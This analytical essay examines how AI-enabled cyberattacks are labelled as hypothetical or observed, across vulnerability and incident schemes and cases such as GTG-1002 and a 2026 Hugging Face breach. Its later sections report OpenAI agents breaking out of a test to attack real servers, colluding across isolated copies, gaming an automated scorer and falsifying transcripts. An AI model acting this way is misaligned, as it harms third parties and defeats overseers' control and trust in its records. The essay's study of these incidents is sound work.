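A verb can show whether a sentence describes a past event or a prediction, even when the sentence is copied without its heading. Meserole relied almost entirely on verbs to make this distinction. He told the subcommittee that cyber risks are "easy to sensationalize and overstate", then separated what attackers had done from what he expected. He said groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea "have used" advanced agents in their operations. Poorly defended targets, such as small water or healthcare operators, may not have been worth a skilled attacker's effort in the past, but he said that "will likely shift" as automation gets easier.

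The verb "have used" doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is. It could describe a single attempt or a long campaign, and Meserole puts his sources in footnotes, which an excerpt may not include. He also writes that frontier agents "can now" perform complex cybersecurity tasks autonomously. This is a reasonable summary in context, because he has just described results from a benchmark and a cyber range and adds a reference to work on real software. A reader who sees only the quoted sentence can't tell how much of the support came from tests.

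Liu and colleagues write that AI models "may" assist in cyberattacks, and they describe two possibilities. In the "uplift scenario" AI helps a human attacker, and in the "autonomy scenario" it "serves as the primary operator" of a complete attack. They then drop the "may" and write in the present tense that autonomy "enables automated cyberattacks" on a scale "previously unimaginable" and "drastically amplifies" the risk. A careful reader will still apply the "may" from the start of the paragraph to these later claims.

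Liu and colleagues use the word "scenario" for both imagined attacks and their test set-ups, so the word alone does not reliably show that an attack is hypothetical. Their benchmark for autonomous attacks, for example, has "32 distinct environments spanning four scenarios". The difference matters because their test results were more modest than the imagined attack. On Cybench, a collection of hacking-competition tasks, the models solved easy and medium challenges but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

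Liu and colleagues dated their results, stating that they had considered only models available by 31 January 2026. In June, Meserole told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos had completed every task in Cybench. The earlier statement that models "consistently fail" the hardest challenges accurately described the experiment, but without the date it would have misled someone reading it that summer.

Some scenarios have no verb, so readers must rely on context to tell that they are hypothetical. The Frontier Model Forum reproduces the thresholds at which its member companies would consider stronger safeguards. It explains that thresholds based on outcomes define specific threat scenarios, and Meta's are of this type. One of them begins "Widespread economic damage to individuals or corporations" and attributes the damage to large-scale fraud. The column heading "Threshold" makes the meaning clear,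 but in a briefing note the same words could equally be a forecast, a worry or a report of last year's losses. Amazon's entry instead describes what AI at a certain level "will be capable of". The Forum notes beneath the table that the thresholds were accurate as of January 2026, which is useful because companies often revise them.

Lists of security weaknesses can also leave it unclear which examples come from real incidents. OWASP, a non-profit organisation, publishes widely used lists of software risks. Slides on NIST's website quote its 2025 list for language models, which describes what certain weaknesses "can" do. OWASP has a separate list for AI agents, and a summary by Aikido, a security company, says that this list is based on incidents in real systems and that OWASP's tracker includes confirmed cases. The summary also gives examples of agents that go wrong, such as one that approves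 unsafe actions and one that deletes backups to save money, but it does not identify which of them, if any, come from the tracker. Readers may well assume that they all do. This is a weakness in Aikido's wording, and not necessarily in OWASP's.

### Assumptions and scores

A reader who knows from a label that an attack is hypothetical may still not know how much of it the author assumed. Of the six documents, the Frontier Model Forum's covers this in the most detail. The Forum asks developers to record their assumptions about the attacker, state which weaknesses and intentions the threat model covers, and revise all of this as incident reports come in. The advice is good, but it is addressed to companies for their own risk management. The document does not include a full worked scenario, and it does not ask developers to mark a narrative as invented or to keep the assumptions attached when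 they publish it. The Forum calls the finished scenarios "concrete narratives" and values them as realistic test cases, but because they are realistic, they need a label once they leave the company.

Brundage and colleagues explain their assumptions at a more general level. In an earlier chapter they argue, for instance, that AI systems can be copied cheaply and that new methods spread quickly, and they work out what this would mean for attackers. The stories then apply this argument. Readers of both chapters can follow the logic, but no story comes with a list of the conditions it depends on. WannaLaugh, for example, requires that criminals adopt a technique within a year or two of its appearance and that a great many old devices remain unprotected. Both conditions appear as events in the narrative and are not labeled as assumptions.

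Martin scores his scenarios from 1 to 10, once for likelihood and once for the chance that they would end in an existential catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The likelihood scores assume a baseline scenario that he sets out separately. He says the scores are based on "initial intuition and judgement" rather than "rigorous evidence or analysis", and are meant to help decide what to study next. He also reports that the AI researchers whose 2019 survey supplied his starting list had a median confidence of only 2 out of 7 in their own estimates.

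This account of where the numbers came from is unusually honest, but it comes on the fifth page. Two pages earlier, the summary table rates war as high in severity and moderate in plausibility, in a column headed "Conclusion (From Report)". The executive summary lists among its "Key Findings" that war is the biggest threat. Martin does give reasons for this ranking, including the long history of new technologies making wars more destructive, but an official who read only the first three pages could mistake a first impression for the result of an investigation. Martin is more candid in the table's final row, which covers futures that are much worse than they could have been without being obviously terrible. He had no firm view of how severe or plausible these were and no story to illustrate them, so he filled the cells with question marks.

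## Which classification schemes separate the possible from the observed?

In most reports, the author decides how to word a hypothetical attack and readers have to interpret the wording. Editors of security catalogues and incident databases instead define a small set of categories and criteria for each. But these schemes classify different things, such as a flaw in a program, an attacker's technique or a harmful event, so an author who borrows a category from one has to know what it describes.

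### Flaws in software

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of types of software and hardware mistakes that can leave a product open to attack. MITRE, the non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, publishes it. MITRE's *Schema Documentation* (2026) describes separate fields in each entry for two kinds of example. A "demonstrative example" illustrates how a weakness "may look in actual code", so the code can be invented. An "observed example" refers to a specific instance in a real product and must include an identifier that readers can look up, typically a number from CVE, a public list of individual software flaws.

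An observed example shows that a real product contained the weakness, but not that anyone attacked the product, since the manufacturer may have found and fixed the flaw first. MITRE tells contributors to leave product names and methods of attack out of the description. A description of a real flaw copied without its field name and CVE number could therefore look much like an invented one.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) comes closer to recording attacks. It gives each flaw a numerical severity score based on its main characteristics, according to *CVSS v4.0 Official Support*, a page from the US government's vulnerability database, NVD. Version 4, released in November 2023, has a field for exploit maturity. *Exploit Maturity*, from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, reproduces the definitions.

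An analyst rates a flaw "Unreported" after finding no public proof-of-concept code, no reported attempts to exploit it and no public tools that make an attempt easier. "Proof-of-Concept" means that demonstration code is public but the analyst still knows of no attempts or tools. "Attacked" applies if someone has reported an attack, successful or not, or if tools that simplify an attack, such as exploit toolkits, are available publicly or privately.

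An analyst can therefore enter "Attacked" for a flaw with no reported attacks. This makes sense because the field measures how likely an attack is, and a toolkit makes attacks easier. But a policy reader who sees the word in a briefing will probably assume that there was a victim.

The default value, "Not Defined", is for flaws on which the analyst has no reliable information. Docs.rs' *cvss 2.2.0*, the documentation for a software library, quotes the rule that scoring treats this value as "Attacked", the worst case. Assuming the worst helps a company decide what to repair first, but it also means that a high score is not evidence of an incident.

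In earlier versions of CVSS, the higher grades depended mainly on how reliably the exploit code worked, and the lowest grade, "Unproven", explicitly included theoretical exploits. Version 4 instead bases the grade on what people have published or reported. Its term "Unreported" is more careful than "Unproven" because it describes what the analyst knows and leaves open whether an attack has taken place.

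### Techniques for attacking AI

MITRE's ATLAS is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, modelled on ATT&CK. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that in September 2025 the organisation added a "Technique Maturity" field to the catalogue's data, which then covered 66 techniques and 33 case studies. The field gives the level of evidence behind a technique's use:

- "Feasible" means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
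- "Demonstrated" means that it has been effective in a red-team exercise, in which security staff play the attackers, or in a demonstration on a realistic system that uses AI.
- "Realized" means that a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident against such a system.

The first two grades both describe demonstrations and differ in how closely the conditions resembled real use. Only "Realized" requires a real attack. A test incident is hard to place because it may have a real victim but no threat actor, and the AI system may be the source of the damage rather than the target.

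Each grade applies to a technique in general. Once an attacker has used a technique against one company, it is "Realized" in every scenario that includes it, even if the imagined attacker is less skilled or the target is better defended. The grade is useful evidence that the technique has been used somewhere, but an author still has to argue that it would work in the setting described.

Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, announced a filter that lets users sort techniques by grade, which they say is meant to help people prioritise "emerging versus mature threats". The grades are only a rough guide to that, since attackers may already be using a "Feasible" technique unnoticed, and defenders may have learned to block a "Realized" one. Cunningham and Dotter also report that MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so an author who quotes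 a grade should say when it applied.

ATLAS also divides its case studies into exercises and incidents, but descriptions of the catalogue do not always make this distinction. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* opens by describing a collection of tactics, techniques and "real-world case studies" that adversaries use. Its first example is a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked one of the company's internal models. The page clearly identifies the attackers as a red team, but someone who read only the opening sentence might assume that every case involved a hostile attacker. Rubinlake's *MITRE ATLAS Assess* is more precise because it repeats MITRE's statement that the catalogue is based on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations.

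### Who has seen the attack?

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) helps an organisation grade how relevant a threat event is to it, based on who has seen or described the event. The examples in the table are invented for the fictional company Northmere Water.

| NIST's grade | Test | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The organisation has seen it | Northmere's staff find an intruder using a contractor's login |
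| Expected | The organisation's peers or partners have seen it | A neighbouring water company finds one |
| Anticipated | A trusted source has reported it | A government agency reports such break-ins at hospitals |
| Predicted | A trusted source has predicted it | The agency warns that such break-ins will start |
| Possible | A somewhat credible source has described it | A little-known blog describes such a break-in |

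There is also a "not applicable" value, for instance for an attack on technology that the organisation does not use.

In NIST's table, the boundary between reports and forecasts falls between "Anticipated" and "Predicted". An "Expected" attack is one that other organisations have already seen, and an "Anticipated" attack is one that a trusted source has already reported. In everyday English, both words describe an attack that has not happened yet, so a public report that uses these grades needs to include their definitions.

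The grade "possible" combines two kinds of uncertainty. The little-known blog might be passing on a rumour about a real break-in or imagining one, and it would receive the same grade either way. An official would want to know which, because investigators can look into a rumour but not a thought experiment.

The grades also depend on which organisation assigns them. A break-in that is "Confirmed" for Northmere is "Expected" for another company. This suits a security team assessing its own risks, but "Confirmed" would mean little to the varied readers of a national report unless the author said who had confirmed it.

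NIST's scheme is unusual in having a grade for predictions. An organisation can also apply it to a whole attack, because NIST lets it define a threat event as either a single action or a sequence of related actions. NIST says that a threat scenario "tells a story", and recommends scenarios for both analysing and communicating risk. The guide's template has a column for the source of information beside the grade, which would help readers tell the blog's rumour from its thought experiment.

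### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The schemes for flaws and techniques do not record whether anyone suffered harm, but the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes actual harms, which it calls AI incidents, from potential dangers, which it calls AI hazards. In the wording reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, an incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be an injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events that "could plausibly lead to" an incident.

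A hazard, as the OECD uses the term, has to exist, so a hypothetical scenario is not itself a hazard. If Northmere were a real company that used an AI assistant with a known weakness, that circumstance could well be a hazard. A story about someone exploiting the weakness would describe what the hazard might lead to, but writing it would not create another hazard. The word "circumstance" is broad, which leaves it somewhat unclear where a hazard begins. One official might count the release of a capable model as a hazard, while another might wait for evidence that someone was preparing to misuse it.

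The OECD also ranks events by severity, placing serious incidents and disasters above ordinary incidents. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster, according to a summary by techUK, a British trade association. The ranking is based on the size of the harm, so a "serious AI hazard" may have little evidence behind it.

*Name it to tame it*, the OECD's account of the work, describes more than 18 months of discussion among experts and policymakers. Other organisations still separate the possible from the observed differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was still no consensus definition of an AI incident by July 2025. Its own working definition includes near misses, events that could have caused real-world harm but did not.

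In the AI Incident Database, an incident is an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. Because an allegation is enough, an entry shows that someone has reported an event, and readers still have to check the evidence for it. The database's editors put alleged harms that have yet to occur or be detected in a separate category, "issues".

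Suppose that an AI agent enters Northmere's network and staff disconnect it before it does any damage. The event would be an incident under the database's definition but a hazard under the OECD's, so a count of "AI incidents" can change with the definition even when the events are the same. The definitions differ even though the two groups were in contact. UL Research Institutes' *Digital Safety Research Institute Helps Define AI Safety Terminology* names two researchers, Kevin Paeth and Sean McGregor, who drew on their experience of developing the database when they advised the OECD.

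The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI separates the possible from the observed by giving developers two duties. The European Commission published the Code in July 2025, and companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to write risk scenarios when they identify and analyse what could go wrong, and to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities. Under the Act, an incident is serious only if it led to an actual outcome, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

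Scenarios and incident reports belong to different procedures, and completing one does not fulfil a developer's duty to complete the other. Readers can lose this distinction when someone copies a single paragraph, as they can with the separate chapters in the report by Trend Micro, UNICRI and Europol.

### One invented attack under seven schemes

The following attack, and all the background to it, is invented.

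A criminal's AI agent contacts the AI assistant at Northmere Water's help desk and tricks it into revealing a contractor's login. The agent uses the login to enter the network, exploits a flaw in the billing software and locks the customer records.

Security testers have shown that the trick works on a realistic assistant, but nobody has reported a criminal using it. Intruders have broken into neighbouring water companies through contractors' logins. The flaw in the billing software has a CVE number and published exploit code, but no known attack or toolkit uses it. A security company that Northmere trusts has predicted the whole attack, which has never happened.

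| Scheme | Part of the attack | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | The trick on the assistant | Demonstrated | Testers have used it on a realistic system |
| CWE | The weakness behind the billing flaw | Observed example | It occurs in a product and has a CVE number |
| CVSS version 4 | The billing flaw | Proof-of-Concept | Exploit code is public, with no known attacks or toolkits |
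| NIST | The use of a contractor's login | Expected | Northmere's peers have seen it |
| NIST | The whole attack | Predicted | A trusted source has predicted it |
| OECD | The assistant's known weakness | Probably a hazard | It could plausibly lead to harm |
| OECD | The whole attack | Neither incident nor hazard | It is a description of something that has not happened |
| AI Incident Database | The whole attack | Not an incident | Nobody alleges harm or near harm |
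| EU Code | The whole attack | Risk scenario | There is no serious incident to report |

"Demonstrated", "observed" and "expected" all appear in the table, and each is correct for one part of the attack. An author could truthfully write that the scenario combines a demonstrated technique with an observed weakness and an expected method of entry. Most readers would take this to mean that the attack, or something very similar, had already happened.

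### Attacks on AI and attacks with AI

ATLAS has a grade for only one step in the example, because the attacker targets an AI system only in that step. Cunningham and Dotter describe ATLAS as covering the methods of adversaries "targeting AI-enabled systems". In many of the scenarios that worry governments, the attacker uses an AI system as a tool against an ordinary computer network. The nine scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled are of this kind.

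Some cases belong to both groups. An attacker who tricks a developer's model into helping with a break-in has manipulated an AI system and then used it against someone else. ATLAS could supply a grade for the manipulation, but a grade for the rest of the break-in would have to come from another source. The GTG-1002 espionage campaign is another such case. An author could describe most of the operators' methods with ATT&CK, but an ATT&CK technique does not show how much of the work an AI system did.

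The most important claim in a scenario about frontier AI is often about what the AI adds to a known attack. Criminals have been stealing logins for decades, so readers gain little from learning that login theft is well documented. The new claim may be that an AI agent can steal logins without help, or from a thousand companies at once. ATLAS and CVSS have no field for how much autonomy the AI system had, and CWE's two kinds of example do not cover it either. A grade from one of these schemes may therefore be good evidence that the familiar step happens, but no evidence that an AI agent can do it in the new way.

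### Assumed steps

ATLAS has no grade for purely hypothetical techniques. Even "Feasible" requires that a technique has worked in research. This rule is sensible for a catalogue that defenders use to decide what to protect, because speculative entries would be almost unlimited and would distract defenders from real threats.

Scenarios, however, usually need such steps. In the earlier calculation based on AISI's cyber range, grading only the measured success rate would hide the assumptions that affected the answer more.

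The nearest graded technique may also be a poor match for a step in a scenario, though authors may be tempted to choose it. Suppose researchers have tricked an AI assistant into revealing one customer's address, and a scenario requires the assistant to reveal an administrator's password. The two steps might share a catalogue entry because both involve tricking an assistant into disclosing information. But if the company never gave its assistant access to passwords, the second step would fail however well the first had worked.

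The other schemes help only partly. An analyst can record a flaw as "Unreported" in CVSS when no exploit is known, but the flaw has to exist. CWE's demonstrative examples may be invented, but they illustrate mistakes in code and could not represent, for example, a criminal's decision to attack a water company. The labels "Predicted" and "Possible" in NIST's table come closest. A reader could learn from them that someone has put the step forward and roughly how far the organisation trusts that source, but not whether the prediction came from an experiment or a guess.

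### Observed steps and observed sequences

A scenario might describe something that has never happened even if every step in it had the highest grade. Suppose an attack has four stages and investigators have seen criminals use five different techniques at each one. An author could combine them into 5⁴, or 625, sequences. If investigators had documented 30 complete attacks, they could have seen at most 30 of those sequences. At least 595 would be undocumented, yet an author could honestly describe all 625 as consisting entirely of observed techniques.

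Many of the new sequences might work, but some would not, because each step has to leave the attacker able to take the next. In one invented case, criminals trick a shop's assistant into revealing a contractor's login. In another, criminals use a contractor's login to reach a hospital's patient records. Both steps worked in their own cases, but Northmere's contractors may have access only to a system for booking repairs, in which case a contractor's login would not help an attacker reach the billing system.

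The order of the steps in an attack also matters. NIST points out that some weaknesses are exposed only after an attacker has exploited others, so it considers analyzing a set of weaknesses together more useful than analyzing each one separately. A flaw in Northmere's billing software may be easy to exploit from inside the network but impossible to reach from outside. A record of someone exploiting it from inside is evidence that the last step of an attack can work if the earlier steps succeed.

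Success rates for individual steps do not settle the matter either. If pᵢ is the share of companies against which step i would work, and an attack needs n steps, the share of companies against which all of them would work lies within these limits:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n steps work) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

If each of an attack's four steps works against 70% of companies, the complete attack could work against anywhere from 0 to 70% of them. The upper limit applies if the same poorly defended companies are vulnerable to every step. The lower limit applies if every company can block at least one step, though not all block the same one. To learn which limit is closer to the truth, someone would have to test the steps together or examine complete attacks, because better data on the separate steps would not show it.

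The sequence needs its own grade, based on evidence that someone has completed the steps in that order. Giving it the grade of its least well-supported step would stop an author from presenting a "Feasible" step as part of a "Realized" attack. But if all four steps were "Realized" separately, the whole attack would also be graded "Realized", even if nobody had carried it out.

Under NIST's scheme, an organisation can treat a whole attack sequence as one threat event and grade it separately from its steps. The guide does not require this, so an organisation that lists only the individual steps could mark every one "Confirmed" and have no entry for the attack as a whole.

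The lack of a complete example does not make an attack unlikely. Attackers may have had no reason to combine the steps until an AI system made that easier, or they may have combined them undetected. A sequence of well-documented steps can justify strengthening a defence even if no one has observed the whole sequence, but the sequence is still a conjecture. An author who calls it "based on real attacks" should say whether attackers took all the steps in one attack or in several unrelated ones.

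## What evidence makes an AI-enabled attack a documented incident?

Someone who reports an AI-enabled attack usually claims that the attack happened, that it involved an AI system, and that the system did a certain share of the work. Each claim needs its own evidence, which often comes from different people. A victim can show that someone broke in, but may be unable to tell whether a person or a program issued the commands. The company that runs an AI model can see what a customer asked the model to do, but may not see whether the attack succeeded.

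The third claim is the hardest to support, partly because "contribution" can mean either the share of the work that the AI did or the difference it made. In one invented case, an AI agent does 90% of the work in a break-in, but the criminals could have finished a day later without it. In another, a gang uses a chatbot only to translate its ransom demands into Danish. The translation is a tiny part of the work, but without it the gang would never have tried to extort Danish companies. Investigators can establish the AI's share of the work from good records, but to establish the difference it made, they have to judge what would have happened without it.

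### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the company's own account of the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says it confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In the ten days after detecting the campaign, it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

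The published evidence is mainly a description of the campaign's six phases, a simplified diagram and two examples comparing how long Claude and the operators each spent on a task. Anthropic does not name any victims or explain how it linked the group to the Chinese state. It also leaves out indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that other organisations could look for in their own logs.

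Anthropic can examine how the operators used Claude, so it is well placed to know whether AI took part. It has less insight into what happened inside the victims' networks, and the report does not explain how Anthropic confirmed the intrusions.

Anthropic bases its best-known claim, that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, on the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and the patterns of activity. At its peak, the system performed several operations per second, too fast for a person giving instructions one at a time. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote back, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a human reader. Both observations are good evidence of automation, but calculating a percentage from them requires deciding what to count.

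Anthropic does not define a unit of tactical work, and Claude's share of the work in its examples depends on the unit used. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while an operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Claude's share was between 86% and 99% measured by time, but 82% measured by the steps listed (nine out of eleven). All of these figures fit the description "largely automated", but without a defined unit, nobody could properly compare them with a percentage from another attack.

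It is also unclear whether the human share includes building the software that coordinated the attack, or checking Claude's work. Anthropic reports that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, so the operators had to check its results. Even a precise percentage would not show how many of the 30 organisations the group could have attacked without Claude.

Critics of the report asked for technical detail they could check. With network addresses and dates, a company that suspected it had been a target could search its logs, and a security firm could compare the campaign with others it had seen. Anthropic doesn't explain in the report why it left this detail out, but there are several plausible reasons. Victims may not want publicity, and attackers can use an investigator's findings to work out what to change. Technical indicators might also have been less useful than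 usual, because the operators relied mostly on open-source tools that many other people use. Anthropic could still show its records to an outside investigator in confidence.

Other publications that repeat the claim do not necessarily add evidence. Bengio and colleagues took the 80–90% figure from Anthropic, the developer, so a report that cites both still relies on a single set of records.

### Real attacks with an unproven link to AI

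In October 2026 someone attacked the refrigeration of French supermarkets. The attack was real, but the suggestion that AI was involved came without evidence. An attack's scale or speed does not prove that AI was used, because criminals have long used ordinary automation. Better evidence would be a call to a language model in the attackers' code, or an AI developer's discovery of an account they had used. Without such evidence, the accurate description is a confirmed attack in which AI's role is unknown, because there is no basis for calling it AI-enabled or for saying that the attackers did not use AI.

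Researchers can also link thousands of attacks to AI at once without supporting evidence. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024 in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security company Safe Security. They state in the executive summary that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". In the body of the paper, they make a different claim, that groups that use AI carried out 2,272 of the attacks, or 80.83%.

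A group that uses AI for one purpose does not necessarily use it in every attack. The paper's figures suggest that Siegel and colleagues classified the groups and then counted all of their attacks. A table lists eight "AI-enabled" groups, from LockBit with 815 attacks to FunkSec with 74, and their totals add up to exactly 2,272, the number of attacks the paper counts as AI-enabled. The result therefore depends heavily on how a few groups are classified. If LockBit were not classified as AI-enabled, the share of attacks counted as AI-enabled would fall from 81% to 52%.

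The table cites weak evidence for these decisions. For four of the groups, which account for 1,707 of the 2,272 attacks (75%), it cites advisories from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. Gooding (2025), writing for the security company Socket, reports that none of the CISA advisories cited in the paper mention AI. For Akira, which accounts for another 314 attacks, the table cites an article whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which is a forecast about a later period than the attacks in the study. The source for FunkSec does concern a group alleged to use AI, but FunkSec carried out fewer than 3% of the attacks.

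Security researchers criticised the paper sharply. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Kevin Beaumont, who argued that incident responders' records point to familiar ways in, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices. This does not rule out AI at other stages, such as writing messages to victims, but the paper needed to show that AI was involved. Techzine reports that specialists could not tell how the paper had determined this. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, said reading the methods made him laugh even harder.

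MIT Sloan withdrew the paper and, Techzine reports, gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. By then the claim had spread. Sivesind wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (September 2025) that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical".

The ransomware attacks may well be real, and some of the criminals probably did use AI, but the withdrawn paper gives no sound basis for estimating how many did.

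### Marking AI use as observed, inferred or unknown

A catalogue can avoid this problem by recording the evidence of AI use separately for each case. In *FragBench*, Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues (2026) collected 35 reports and marked the evidence of AI use in each. They were building a benchmark for detecting attackers who spread a harmful request across separate conversations with an AI model.

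| Evidence of AI use | What it means | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Observed | The provider's records show it, or deployed malware calls a language model | 18 | GTG-1002 |
| Inferred (FragBench's word is "likely") | A company infers it from traces such as the style of the attackers' material | 4 | COINBAIT, a phishing kit |
| Unknown | Nobody has confirmed it | 13 | The ransomware attack on London Drugs, a Canadian pharmacy chain |

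The marks record only whether AI took part, not how much it contributed or whether there was an attack. The 13 unknown cases include two statistics about fraud and phishing, an underground market for AI tools, and two malware samples that nobody had seen in use. Mehta and colleagues explain this in their notes, but someone who read only that they had catalogued 35 "cyber-incident reports" would probably assume there were 35 attacks.

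The other eight unknown cases are real attacks that nobody claims involved AI. Mehta and colleagues included them to test whether their method could handle a wider range of attacks. But the table that lists them has a column headed "Key LLM-Acceleration Point", which appears to identify where a large language model could have helped. Someone who sees only a row copied from this table could easily think that a model did help.

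The categories also change slightly within the paper. Of the 24 campaigns used in the benchmark, Mehta and colleagues count 13 as observed, put five in a middle group and leave six as unconfirmed. The middle group includes malware that nobody had seen deployed, whereas the full catalogue leaves such malware unmarked. Two samples, PROMPTFLUX and MalTerminal, are therefore in the middle group in the benchmark count but unknown in the full catalogue. Either choice is defensible, but an author who quotes a mark needs to quote its definition too.

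"Observed" can also mean observed only by the company that published the report. GTG-1002 receives the strongest mark because Anthropic had direct records of the group's use of Claude, but outsiders have not been able to examine those records. A second mark could show whether anyone independent has checked the evidence. This would have distinguished GTG-1002 from the breach at Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face breach

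In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models. The incident happened during a cybersecurity test, but it is much better documented than GTG-1002.

The Journal, an Irish news site, reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. The victim and the developer of the models therefore agreed that the attack had happened and that AI had carried it out.

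Despite the agreement, some people wondered whether the episode was a marketing stunt. Anila Mjeda, a cybersecurity lecturer at Munster Technological University, told The Journal that the incident itself "appears to be broadly corroborated", but that how to interpret it was a separate matter. OpenAI's later account also included details that a company would be unlikely to choose for publicity. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and taken full control of at least one production machine. OpenAI also admitted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

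Accounts of why the agents attacked changed over time. In late July, after Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem, Fortune (2026) described the models as looking through Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the ExploitGym benchmark. An employee who worked on the post-mortem said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its systems but had to infer their aims from those actions.

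OpenAI also had the agents' transcripts, which include their written reasoning, and it let outsiders read over a thousand of them. Two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Redwood Research's version (2026) is the same report on another website, so METR and Redwood count as one independent source.

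The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts this with an earlier belief that one or two agents were responsible. Part of the confusion may have come from mixing up models and agents. In July, OpenAI had spoken of a combination of two models, and METR found that two models accounted for all or nearly all of the activity. But OpenAI was running many copies of them.

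METR and Redwood also revised the explanation of the motive. The agents already had a way to produce the answers to their tasks, but their reasoning showed that they expected the automated scorer to reject answers obtained improperly. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Only someone with access to the agents' reasoning could have identified this motive with much confidence.

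Which records the investigators saw also mattered. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample was useful for studying the attack but could not show how many agents had stayed out of it. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back and provided a broader set of 1,196 transcripts, covering agents that had used the main message board. To check whether this set was complete, the investigators tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages to their transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

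The investigators' independence had limits. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, supplied the records and could redact non-public information, although the investigators said they had noted any other removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. They acknowledged that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

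The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and the investigators could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The attacking agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect.

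The investigation did not cover the extent of the damage. METR did not check the figure of 41 servers or assess OpenAI's safeguards, and the investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes separate work with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. "Independently investigated" is therefore accurate for the agents' behaviour, but not for everything OpenAI has published about the breach.

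The investigators also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR had called for investigations into such causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The evidence of how much AI contributed is unusually clear. The agents organised the attack themselves and assigned tasks to one another. This does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility, because people created the conditions for the attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the models were operating under reduced safeguards. An estimated 30–40% of the programs in the benchmark were also impossible to break into by the required method, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. Hazel Murray, who holds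 the chair of cybersecurity at Munster Technological University, told The Journal that OpenAI was responsible for preventing what happened.

OpenAI also corrected its public account as it learned more. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI added that four accounts on outside services had been used to a limited extent, and clarified that GPT-6 Astra was not involved. Dated corrections like these let readers tell which version an article relied on. An article from July could accurately report what OpenAI had disclosed by then and still be wrong about the scale of the attack.

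### What tests show about criminals and states

The Hugging Face breach was not the only time an AI system left its test and reached real systems. In August 2026, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 test runs. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. That attack took place entirely in a simulation, although the result sounds more alarming than the August one.

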